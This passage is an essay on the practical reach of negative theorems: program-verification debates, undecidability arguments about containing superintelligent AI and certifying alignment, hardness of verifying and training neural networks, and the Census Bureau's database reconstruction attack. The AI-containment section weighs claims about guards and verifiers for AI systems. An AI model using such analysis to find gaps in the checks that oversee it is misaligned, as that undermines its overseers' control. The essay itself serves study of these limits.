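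Their other objections were about software. Someone has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can show that this step was done correctly. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Programs change constantly, and a proof about one version may be useless for the next.

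A negative theorem played a small part in the argument. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer had shown that a computer able to decide every statement of a simple logical theory up to about a thousand bits long would have to fill the observable universe. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect shorter proofs about programs, and concluded that fully automatic verifiers were "out of the question". This reads too much into the theorem, which concerns the hardest statements of a given length. The statements that arise in verifying a particular program may be much easier.

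Many readers were delighted with the article, and Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were among those who wrote in to praise it. Pomerantz, a business computing manager, said it had explained why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40% went on enhancements for users. Hill concluded that avoiding wrong specifications was more urgent than proving that programs met them.

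In his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), published in the same issue, Leslie Lamport objected that a general election can't decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later comment on the letter, he said De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and its most naive supporters, of whom he admitted there were quite a few.

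The effect on funding is hard to establish. In *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, based on an online discussion with De Millo and Lipton, Bill Gasarch (2021) reports that the article reduced funding and discouraged students, but he gives no figures. A verification researcher commented that many people had lost their jobs because of it, and Gasarch suggested that the prediction may have been self-fulfilling. The argument did reach funders early. De Millo and colleagues thank Marvin Denicoff, the naval research official who later recalled Rosenblatt's funding problems, for letting them address a Defense Department conference.

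Yet military support for verification grew after the article appeared. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Air Force's computer security programme lost its funding in 1976, the year before De Millo and colleagues first presented their argument. In 1980 Stephen Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security initiative, described verification as its main technology programme. From 1985 the Pentagon's highest security rating required a machine-assisted argument that a system's design matched a formal model of security. In Britain, Paulson obtained a grant for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and started work on it in earnest in 1986, as he recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025).

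The Pentagon didn't require proofs about the code itself, because the tools were too weak. On one successful project of about 4,000 lines, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. A team at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35 to 40% of a small kernel and never finished. The article may have damaged the field's reputation in American universities, but such slow progress would have disappointed sponsors anyway.

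### What engineers later verified

Programs like Isabelle weakened the objection that nobody would read the proofs. A small, carefully written core checks every step, so people need to trust only the core and the statement it has checked. In 2009 an Australian team used Isabelle to prove that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. seL4 is a counterexample to De Millo and colleagues' assertion of the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task.

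An independent test of CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified, suggests that such proofs help. Researchers at the University of Utah used random C programs to check whether compilers translated them correctly, and found bugs in all the other compilers they tried. A reader's comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) quotes their finding that about six years of processor time turned up no translation errors in the verified part of CompCert.

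The objections about cost and specifications have held up better. Lipton quotes Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, who wrote in 2019 that verification of large software systems was "still a rarity". Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, conceded in a 1996 paper, which Regehr quotes, that incorrect programs had turned out to be a far less serious problem than predicted. In one talk, Hoare proved that a program sorted a list correctly, then pointed out that a program printing only zeros would meet the same specification, because the specification required the output to be in order but not to contain the original numbers.

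The philosopher James Fetzer raised another objection in the late 1980s. Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* explains that he considered program verification a "category mistake", since even a verified program has to run on an imperfect physical machine. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the hardware worked. Fetzer's point limits what a proof guarantees, but mistakes in the program are still worth removing.

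Mathematics has changed more than De Millo and colleagues expected. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of it in Coq, a program like Isabelle that checks every step. Thomas Hales also completed a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, after people had described his original proof as only 99% certain. Lipton still thinks a good proof should explain as well as confirm. He points to Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, which other mathematicians understood within days and helped her extend to 24 dimensions.

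The statements of both theorems are short enough for people to check that the computer has the right ones. A reader of Gasarch's post made this point about the Kepler conjecture, and thought that software verification would still be limited by how hard it is to write specifications. If AI makes long proofs easy to produce, engineers will have to spend more of their effort deciding what to prove.

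### Undecidability in arguments about AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied computability theory to AI systems far more intelligent than any human. They argue that strict containment would require an algorithm that determines whether a program will harm people. Such an algorithm can't exist, because if we gave it a program that runs another program A on an input i and then does something harmful, we could tell from its answer whether A stops. This is the proof of Rice's theorem with harm in place of squaring.

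The proof shows that no checker can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones, but not that every superintelligent system is impossible to contain. A guard can refuse to run any program that it can't prove harmless. The theorem doesn't determine how many useful programs such a guard would approve, which is the practical question. The same proof applies to spreadsheet macros, which companies contain reasonably well by restricting what they can do. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that simulating a superintelligence would be infeasible in practice, which may well be true but doesn't follow from undecidability.

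*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes an earlier application of Rice's theorem to machine containment. The theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes, but whether a machine is contained also depends on factors such as its network connections. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Its title describes a more modest limit, since a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs can still protect people.

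Rice's theorem concerns methods that work for every program, whereas interpretability researchers usually study one model at a time. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about that model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. It therefore doesn't show that interpretability can never fully explain a large model, as some have argued on the grounds that such a model can in principle carry out any computation.

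Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls aligning AI by machine learning a "fundamental logical contradiction". Yao argues that engineers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that they would need that list to produce enough training examples. This assumes that a model can learn a rule only from comprehensive examples, whereas the purpose of machine learning is to generalise from incomplete ones. Yao also claims to prove that safe policies have "measure zero", so that finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But members of a set with measure zero can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers.

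Yao claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a SAT formula has no solution. Yao infers that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. This inference confuses two worst cases. It is reasonable to require a system to be safe even on its worst input, but the hardness result is about the systems that are hardest to verify, and developers don't have to build those.

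Agarwal (2026) argues more carefully in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verification method can have all three of these properties: never certifying a misaligned system, never rejecting an aligned one, and always running in polynomial time. A method can have any two of them. Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision, and relies on NP-hardness for them instead.

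Agarwal's second argument, which doesn't depend on NP-hardness, is weaker. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those values, so a finite set of tests may fail to distinguish them. But anyone who can read θ inside the system can tell immediately whether it is aligned. The argument therefore applies only to verifiers that treat a system as a black box, although Agarwal extends it to all efficient ones, and it is a good reason to look inside models.

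### Verifying neural networks

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it also has a finite number of possible inputs. Checking such a network is therefore decidable, because a checker could in principle try every input. This method is hopeless in practice, since there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

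Most verifiers use the network's structure instead. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for input z. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of activity.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that breaks a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. We can see why by building a SAT formula into a network. Each variable is an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "x or y or not z", the network computes 1 − max(0, z − x − y), which for inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. The network also adds 2|x − ½| for each variable x, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when x is 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the total can reach m + n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast way to verify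 that the total always stays below m + n would therefore solve SAT quickly.

As with SAT solvers, people have built useful tools despite this worst case. Many verifiers begin with interval analysis, pushing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If the result is inconclusive, they pick a ReLU, consider the active and inactive cases separately, and repeat. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, checked networks with 300 ReLUs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, although some checks took hours. More recent tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually proving that small changes to a particular picture can't change its label.

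An experiment by Agarwal shows how much verification depends on the method. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs, 32 ReLUs and one output to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval analysis certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output above 0.0002. Agarwal attributes this gap to the impossibility theorem. But 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear in each, so a program could find the exact minimum almost instantly by checking the regions' corners. The output may also fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, since the network's accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%.

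An objection similar to Fetzer's applies to neural network verification. Verifiers often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can make a network misclassify an image even when a verifier has ruled out misclassification for that image.

Language models are much larger than the networks that these tools can handle. They also increasingly work as agents that run programs and store notes in files. If an agent's memory can grow without limit, questions about everything it will ever do may again be undecidable, though limiting its memory or number of steps removes this problem. Specifications are a harder problem, because nobody knows how to write "the answer harms no one" as a simple inequality between outputs, the way one can write "the label stays the same". Agarwal sensibly recommends that any claim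 about a model's safety state which inputs and specification it covers, and what it leaves out.

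## Training neural networks: hard in theory, routine in practice

Training a neural network is NP-hard, like verifying one, and theorists have known this since the late 1980s. Engineers still routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorems cover a network of fixed size that has to fit whatever data it is given, whereas engineers choose the network and work with data full of patterns. Machine learning researchers turned away from neural networks in the late 1990s, but they mostly blamed practical difficulties and a lack of guarantees. The hardness theorems seem to have played only a small part.

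### Judd's theorem and the three-node network

Back-propagation was slow on the computers of the 1980s, and theorists wanted to know whether a much faster method could exist. Stephen Judd studied what he called the loading problem. Given a network's wiring and a list of inputs with their correct outputs, can we set the units so that the network reproduces the whole list? Judd (1988) proved in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* that this problem is NP-complete. According to Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, it stays NP-complete even if the network has only two layers and three connections into each unit, if there are only three examples, or if the network needs to get only 67% of the examples right.

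Judd's hard networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs, so a simple network might still have been easy to train. In 1988, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* showed that even a simple network can be hard to train. Their network has n inputs, two hidden threshold units connected to every input, and one threshold unit that combines the hidden units into an output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of examples.

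The proof turns set splitting, an NP-complete puzzle, into training data. The puzzle is to divide items into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes an input. The network must output 0 when exactly one input is on, and 1 when no input is on or when the inputs that are on form one of the listed sets.

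One solution to the puzzle puts item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other. The table shows how this solution determines the hidden units' weights. Each hidden unit fires if its sum is above −½, and the output unit fires if both hidden units do.

| Inputs | Correct output | First unit: 3x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 3x<sub>3</sub> | Second unit: −x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> |
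|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The construction also works in reverse. In any such network that fits the data, at least one hidden unit must switch off for each single item, so we can group the items by which unit does so. If the first unit switched off for both item 1 and item 2, either weight alone would lower the sum from 0 to below the threshold. Both together would lower it further, so the unit would also switch off for the set {1, 2}, but the correct output for that set is 1. The groups therefore solve the puzzle, and a fast training algorithm would also split sets quickly. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples to rule out output units that combine the hidden units in some other way.

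The theorem applies to an algorithm that must find a perfect fit whenever one exists, for a fixed network and any set of examples. It doesn't cover how well the network handles new inputs, or whether another network could learn the same examples easily. Blum and Rivest gave a case where one can. If the output unit computes XOR and the inputs can take three values, training the three-node network is still NP-complete. Let A and B be the weighted sums in the hidden units, minus their thresholds. XOR is true when A and B have opposite signs, so that A × B is negative. Multiplying out A × B gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A perceptron that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit everything the three-node network can, and linear programming, a standard method, finds its weights efficiently. With 100 original inputs, the perceptron needs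 about 5,000 extra ones.

Theorists call learning "proper" if the answer must have a prescribed form and "improper" if any accurate predictor will do. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that hardness of proper learning doesn't imply hardness of improper learning.

Blum and Rivest were right that choosing a simple network doesn't guarantee easy training. But they also inferred that methods such as back-propagation were likely to run slowly, which doesn't follow from a worst-case theorem. Honavar objected that Judd's measure of difficulty left out regularities in the data and the freedom to choose a suitable network. Judd agreed in *A Reply to Honavar's Book Review* (1992). He wrote that "the devil" could make training exceedingly difficult by picking the network and the data, but that researchers pick their own networks and aren't malicious. He added that nobody yet had a theory of how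 to choose well.

### The turn to convex methods

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt) reports that neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s and fell out of favour only around 1998. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines (SVMs) were more likely to be. If the theorems had driven researchers away from neural networks, the decline should have begun soon after 1988.

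An SVM finds the flat boundary between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. It can find the boundary it would get with a huge number of extra inputs, such as every product of up to five of the original ones, without calculating those inputs. Blum and Rivest's pairwise products are a small example of such extra inputs.

NP-hardness did influence the design of SVMs. If no flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, finding the one with the fewest errors on the training data is NP-complete. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) avoided this problem by minimizing the total size of the errors instead of their number. One example that is wrong by five units then counts for more than three that are each wrong by one unit, so the result may contain more errors than necessary. But the problem becomes convex, meaning roughly that the error surface is shaped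 like a bowl, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a point that is only better than its neighbors. Cortes and Vapnik used the negative theorem well, by switching to a goal they could reach. The theorem they cited is about flat boundaries, though, so it was no reason to prefer SVMs to networks with hidden layers.

The loss functions of networks with hidden layers aren't convex. LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, gave the example of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which has to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If reversing the sign of the hidden unit's input only reverses the sign of its output, then reversing the signs of both weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so there are two equally good solutions. Halfway between them both weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero and the loss is higher, which can't happen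 between two minima of a convex function.

Non-convexity is different from NP-hardness. Finding the single direction along which a dataset varies most is a non-convex problem, and standard algorithms solve it efficiently. Yet critics of neural networks usually complained about non-convexity. *Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Roux and colleagues, 2005) reports that people saw the lack of convexity as a major disadvantage. LeCun described a fear of methods without convergence guarantees. Simard and colleagues blamed a belief that good results required "arcane black magic". In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), Yoshua Bengio recalled that many researchers had thought it impossible to overcome the problem of local minima, which are places where every small change makes the error worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. He and his colleagues had struggled to publish and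 to persuade graduate students to work on networks.

None of these complaints depended on Judd's work or Blum and Rivest's, though the theorems may have made them more respectable. The sceptics also had practical evidence. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, acknowledge that networks with more than two or three layers had been difficult to train. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, LeCun reports error rates of 1.6% for a plain two-layer network and 1.4% for an SVM, which also came with a guarantee.

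Specialised networks made fewer errors than SVMs, especially on harder data. Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% error on MNIST with a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and a training set enlarged with distorted copies of the digits. The best SVM in their comparison had 0.6% error. LeCun reported a larger difference on photographs of objects with cluttered backgrounds, where an SVM had 43.3% error and a convolutional network 7.8%. He said that when evidence and theory disagree, "the theory is wrong," and that the field had an epidemic of "convexivitis."

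LeCun was right about what to build, but the slogan is misleading here. Theory hadn't guaranteed that neural networks would work, but it hadn't predicted that they would fail either.

### Why training usually works

LeCun also gave the most useful practical explanation, which was that gradient descent is unreliable when a network is just large enough for its task. His remedy was to make the network much larger than necessary and discourage it from overfitting. Lin and Vitter (1991), in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, had already asked how much it would help to use a network larger than the smallest possible one.

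Making the network large enough removes the obstacle in the theorems. With at least as many hidden ReLUs as examples, a two-layer network can fit any data in which identical inputs have identical labels. We can construct one by projecting the examples onto a line so that no two different inputs coincide. The first ReLU becomes active just before the first example, and we choose its output weight so that the network fits that example. The second becomes active between the first two examples, so it doesn't affect the first, and we can choose its weight to fit the second. Continuing along the line fits every example without any search. But this network is little more than a lookup table, and there is no reason to expect it to do well on new inputs.

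Engineers don't build networks this way, so the more important question is what gradient descent does. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that it reaches zero training error on a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, provided that no two inputs are multiples of each other. The width their proof requires grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For the 60,000 digits in MNIST, that is more than 10<sup>28</sup> hidden units, whereas Simard and colleagues' two-layer network had 800. The hidden weights in the proof also barely move from their random starting values, but practical networks seem to learn useful features in their hidden layers. The theorem therefore shows that enough width can make training easy, but not why training works on the networks people use.

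Another approach is to make the training problem convex. Bengio and colleagues did this by letting the algorithm add hidden units one at a time. But each step involves finding a flat boundary that minimises a weighted sum of errors, the kind of problem Cortes and Vapnik had deliberately avoided. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen later found an exact convex version of training for two-layer ReLU networks. Solving it takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed, but the network may need as many hidden units as there are training examples. In *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, Zeger and Pilanci (2026) still describe non-convexity as an obstacle to understanding deep networks.

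People also settle for good solutions instead of the best one. Bengio wrote in 2016 that in a large enough network, most local minima are nearly as good as the global minimum, and called the worry about bad ones a myth. A network of any size can still have bad local minima. If all the hidden ReLUs are inactive on every example, the network outputs a constant, and no small change to the weights will activate any of them, so gradient descent stays stuck there. The claim therefore has to be about where gradient descent usually ends up from an ordinary random start. The evidence for that is mostly experimental, and the available proofs rely on simplified networks or extreme width.

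Lowering the standard is not enough by itself to avoid the hardness theorems either. Judd's result holds even if a third of the answers may be wrong. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) point out that when it is hard to tell whether zero error is possible, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible error, because any multiple of zero is zero.

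The remaining possibility is that the data may make training easier. Honavar suggested in 1992 that training might be tractable when similar inputs have similar outputs, or when images contain compact, connected shapes instead of random dots. Simard and colleagues' results fit this idea. Shuffling the pixels of every digit in the same way would not change how well a fully connected network learns, because its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network uses that information, and theirs did better, with 0.4% errors against 0.7% on the same distorted images. But nobody has proved that natural images or text have a particular property that makes gradient descent succeed on the networks engineers train. Similarly, SAT solvers exploit a structure in industrial formulas that no one can yet define.

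### The theorems that remain

Later work has extended the hardness results to the ReLU networks in use today. The table, based on Froese and Hertrich's paper, shows how hard it is to decide whether two-layer ReLU networks of different sizes can fit n examples perfectly.

| Number of inputs | Number of hidden units | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Any | Fixed at 2 or more | NP-hard |
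| Fixed at 2 or more | Any number below n | NP-hard |
| Fixed | Fixed | Polynomial time |
| Any | n or more | A perfect fit always exists |

Froese and Hertrich proved the result for two inputs, which is surprising because one can draw such data on a sheet of paper. They used functions shaped like a levee, a long straight bank that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Four ReLUs make one levee. Carefully placed examples force each levee to point in one of a few permitted directions, and each direction represents a choice in a puzzle similar to SAT. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for data with a fixed number of inputs. This does not contradict Froese and Hertrich's result, because the algorithm also requires a network of fixed size.

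A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to be practical in that case. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite takes on the order of n<sup>dk</sup> steps for n examples, d inputs and k hidden units. With 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten hidden units, this is on the order of 10<sup>60</sup> steps.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the best weights for even a single ReLU is NP-hard when no perfect fit exists. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that one version of the training problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than anything in NP. Perfect weights in that version may be irrational, so nobody can write them down exactly for a checker.

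Minimizing the size of a network is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of units a two-hidden-layer ReLU network needs to compute a given function. Engineers avoid the problem by using more units than necessary.

All these theorems allow an adversary to choose the data. Parity is a more practical warning, because gradient descent fails to learn most parity functions on many bits, even when the inputs are random and the network is large enough to represent them. So making a network larger isn't always enough, and the success of language models doesn't refute the theory.

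### Does trainable mean readable?

A network that is trainable is not necessarily understandable, or the reverse. The fact that engineers can train networks despite Judd's hardness theorems therefore does not by itself mean that interpretability researchers can expect to get around the hardness theorems in their own field.

Du and colleagues' theorem holds for any labels, so a wide enough network can learn even 60,000 random labels by gradient descent. Almost any such list has no description much shorter than itself, as the discussion of Kolmogorov complexity showed. No short explanation could therefore account for all of the network's answers, and the network is not readable in any useful sense. By contrast, a network that computes a large parity by counting the relevant bits can be explained in a sentence, but gradient descent would be very unlikely to find it.

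On natural data the two properties might still have a common cause. If images and text consist of parts that recur in many combinations, a network may learn those parts, and people may be able to recognise them. Bengio mentions experiments in which units in deeper layers tended to correspond to more abstract things, such as a desk. This is encouraging, but a network could also use regularities that people have no concepts for.

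The ways around the difficulty of training also don't transfer easily to interpretability. Making a network larger helps an engineer but gives an interpretability researcher more to explain. LeCun could say that it doesn't matter which of many equivalent minima a network ends up in, because they give similar error rates, but it may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers. Engineers can also check whether a solution is good enough by testing it on held-out examples, while researchers have no equally simple test of an explanation. An explanation that is right for 99% of inputs may miss the rare behaviour that a safety researcher is looking for.

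In his reply to Honavar, Judd wrote that engineers choose their networks, but neuroscientists have to study the ones they find in nature. Researchers who receive a finished language model are in much the same position as the neuroscientists. Developers can still choose, as engineers do, and could train networks that are easier to explain.

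## Database reconstruction: a privacy theorem that was slow to be heeded

In 2003 two computer scientists proved that anyone who publishes enough accurate statistics about a group of people also reveals nearly all of the underlying records. Statistical agencies carried on as before, as engineers training neural networks had done despite the hardness theorems. The engineers could do so safely because they were working on easier problems than those theorems cover, but the privacy theorem came much closer to describing what the agencies did. The US Census Bureau redesigned its protections only after its own staff had rebuilt millions of records from its 2010 tables. In June 2026 the US government banned the method the Bureau had adopted.

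### The theorem

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modelled a database as a list of n bits, one per person. A 1 might mean the person has a certain disease. An attacker can pick any group of people and ask how many have a 1, and the owner adds some error to each answer to protect privacy.

Suppose the attacker gets an answer about every possible group, each within E of the truth, and then finds any list of n bits that also fits every answer to within E. Some people may have a 1 in the real database but a 0 in the attacker's list. The true total for this group is its size, and its total in the list is 0. Both totals are within E of the owner's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same is true of the people with a 0 in the database and a 1 in the list, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up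 to 25, at least 900 bits are right.

Asking about all 2<sup>n</sup> groups is impossible for a large database, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. It needs only about n(log n)<sup>2</sup> questions about random groups, provided that the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n. A list that is wrong about many people usually misses the total for a random group by something on the order of √n, which is more than such small errors can explain. A list that fits all the answers is therefore unlikely to be wrong about many people, and linear programming can find one. For a million people, √n is 1,000, which is 0.2% of a count of half a million.

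The theorem applies whether the owner produces the errors by random noise, rounding or some other method. It doesn't apply if the owner answers only a few questions, and Dinur and Nissim showed that much smaller errors can then be enough to protect privacy.

A reader can sometimes reconstruct a small database by hand. Suppose an agency never publishes a figure about one person alone, but does publish these figures for a block with four residents.

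| Group | Number of people | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 35 |
| Female | 3 | 30 |
| Aged 18 or over | 3 | 44 |
| Married | 2 | 48 |

All the ages add up to 140 and the female ages to 90, so the one male is 50. The adults' ages add up to 132, so the child is 8, and she must be a girl. That leaves two women whose ages add up to 82. The two married people's ages add up to 96, not 82, so they must be the man and a woman of 46. The other woman is 36 and unmarried.

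### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard, under which published statistics should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without them. Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that useful statistics can't meet it. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents described themselves as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows this can guess a resident's race with 96.7% confidence, even if that resident never filled in the form.

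Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith replaced this standard in 2006 with differential privacy, which limits how much difference one person's record can make. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a single count, the owner can meet this condition by adding random noise x with probability density (ε/2)e<sup>−ε|x|</sup>. One person changes the count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>.

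If ε = 0.5, this factor is about 1.65. The noise averages 2 in size and stays within 6 about 95% of the time. Noise that large could ruin a count of 12 people on a block, but it makes no practical difference to a count of 100,000 in a city.

The values of ε for different statistics add up. If an agency publishes 100 counts about the same people with a total ε of 0.5, each count gets an ε of 0.005 and its noise averages 200. With more careful accounting, the noise grows only roughly as the square root of the number of counts. For about n counts, this is in line with Dinur and Nissim's threshold of √n, so differential privacy comes close to the best that their theorem allows. It also lets an agency choose how to balance privacy and accuracy and make that choice public.

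### Why agencies carried on

The Census Bureau knew of this research and used a variant of differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, a map of where people live and work. Yet for the 2010 census it relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging some households' records between places before making the tables. It then published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. Many of these statistics were for single census blocks, which can have just one resident.

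Abowd and colleagues blame an assumption that combining people's data in tables protects their privacy. The Bureau released individual records only for a 10% sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. It put no such limits on tables, even though someone might be able to reconstruct individual records from them. Major textbooks recommended separate rules for records and tables.

A better reason to hesitate was that the efficient attack uses random groups of people, whereas census tables count people by fixed categories such as age and sex. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee that anyone could reconstruct the census, though nearly 500 published statistics per person should have been a strong warning.

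Diffix, a commercial query system, matched the theorem's conditions more closely because it added modest noise and did not limit the number of queries. In 2018 Aloni Cohen and Nissim attacked it with linear programming in a challenge run by the company behind it, and recovered the target data perfectly.

### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

John Abowd, an economist who had worked on OnTheMap, became the Bureau's chief scientist in 2016. The next year he described the reconstruction theorem as the death knell for detailed public tables. His team tested this claim on the 2010 census, using only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They wrote each count in those tables as an equation about the unknown records and had a standard optimisation program find whole-number solutions for every block and neighbourhood. Each reconstructed record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

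A second program searched for the solution that differed most from the first. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, it proved that only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were grouped into 38 bands. One such block, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Only one was a man aged 67 to 69, and he was White and not Hispanic. A neighbour who knew his age could look up his race without any confidential data.

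Nationally, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a real census response when ages were grouped into bands, and 46.6% matched on exact age. Even a perfect reconstruction would have matched only 96.4%, because the tables came from the swapped records, and only that share of them matched the original responses.

To add names to the reconstructed records, the team linked them by block, sex and age to commercial data that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011. This produced 166 million possible identifications, of which 68 million were correct about race and ethnicity. The commercial data were often wrong, so the team repeated the attack with accurate details from the census itself. This produced 268 million possible identifications, of which 209 million were correct. The Bureau had published lower figures from earlier versions of the attack, beginning with 52 million correct identifications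 in 2019.

### How much of the match was chance?

Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, became the best-known critic. He, Anderson and colleagues had already questioned the need for a new system in *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* (2018). Ruggles and David Van Riper later compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They filled imaginary blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block a little over half the time. They concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

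Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar point about race. Anyone can guess that a person belongs to the majority group on their block, and the census is supposed to allow this inference. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities.

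Muralidhar's objection is the easiest to answer. Many reconstructions exist, but they are very similar. When ages are grouped into bands, no two reconstructions can differ in more than about a fifth of all records, and all of them get age band and sex right. Abowd and colleagues also argue that Ruggles and Van Riper let one real person match many random ones, which inflated their estimate of how often matches occur by chance.

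But Abowd and colleagues' own comparison with guessing shows that the critics were right about the headline totals. The table gives the percentage of identifications that were correct about race and ethnicity when the attacker had accurate data. The last column covers people who live on a block with only one possible reconstruction, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and do not belong to its largest racial and ethnic group.

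| Method | Everyone | Most vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the block's largest group | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3 | 20.2 |

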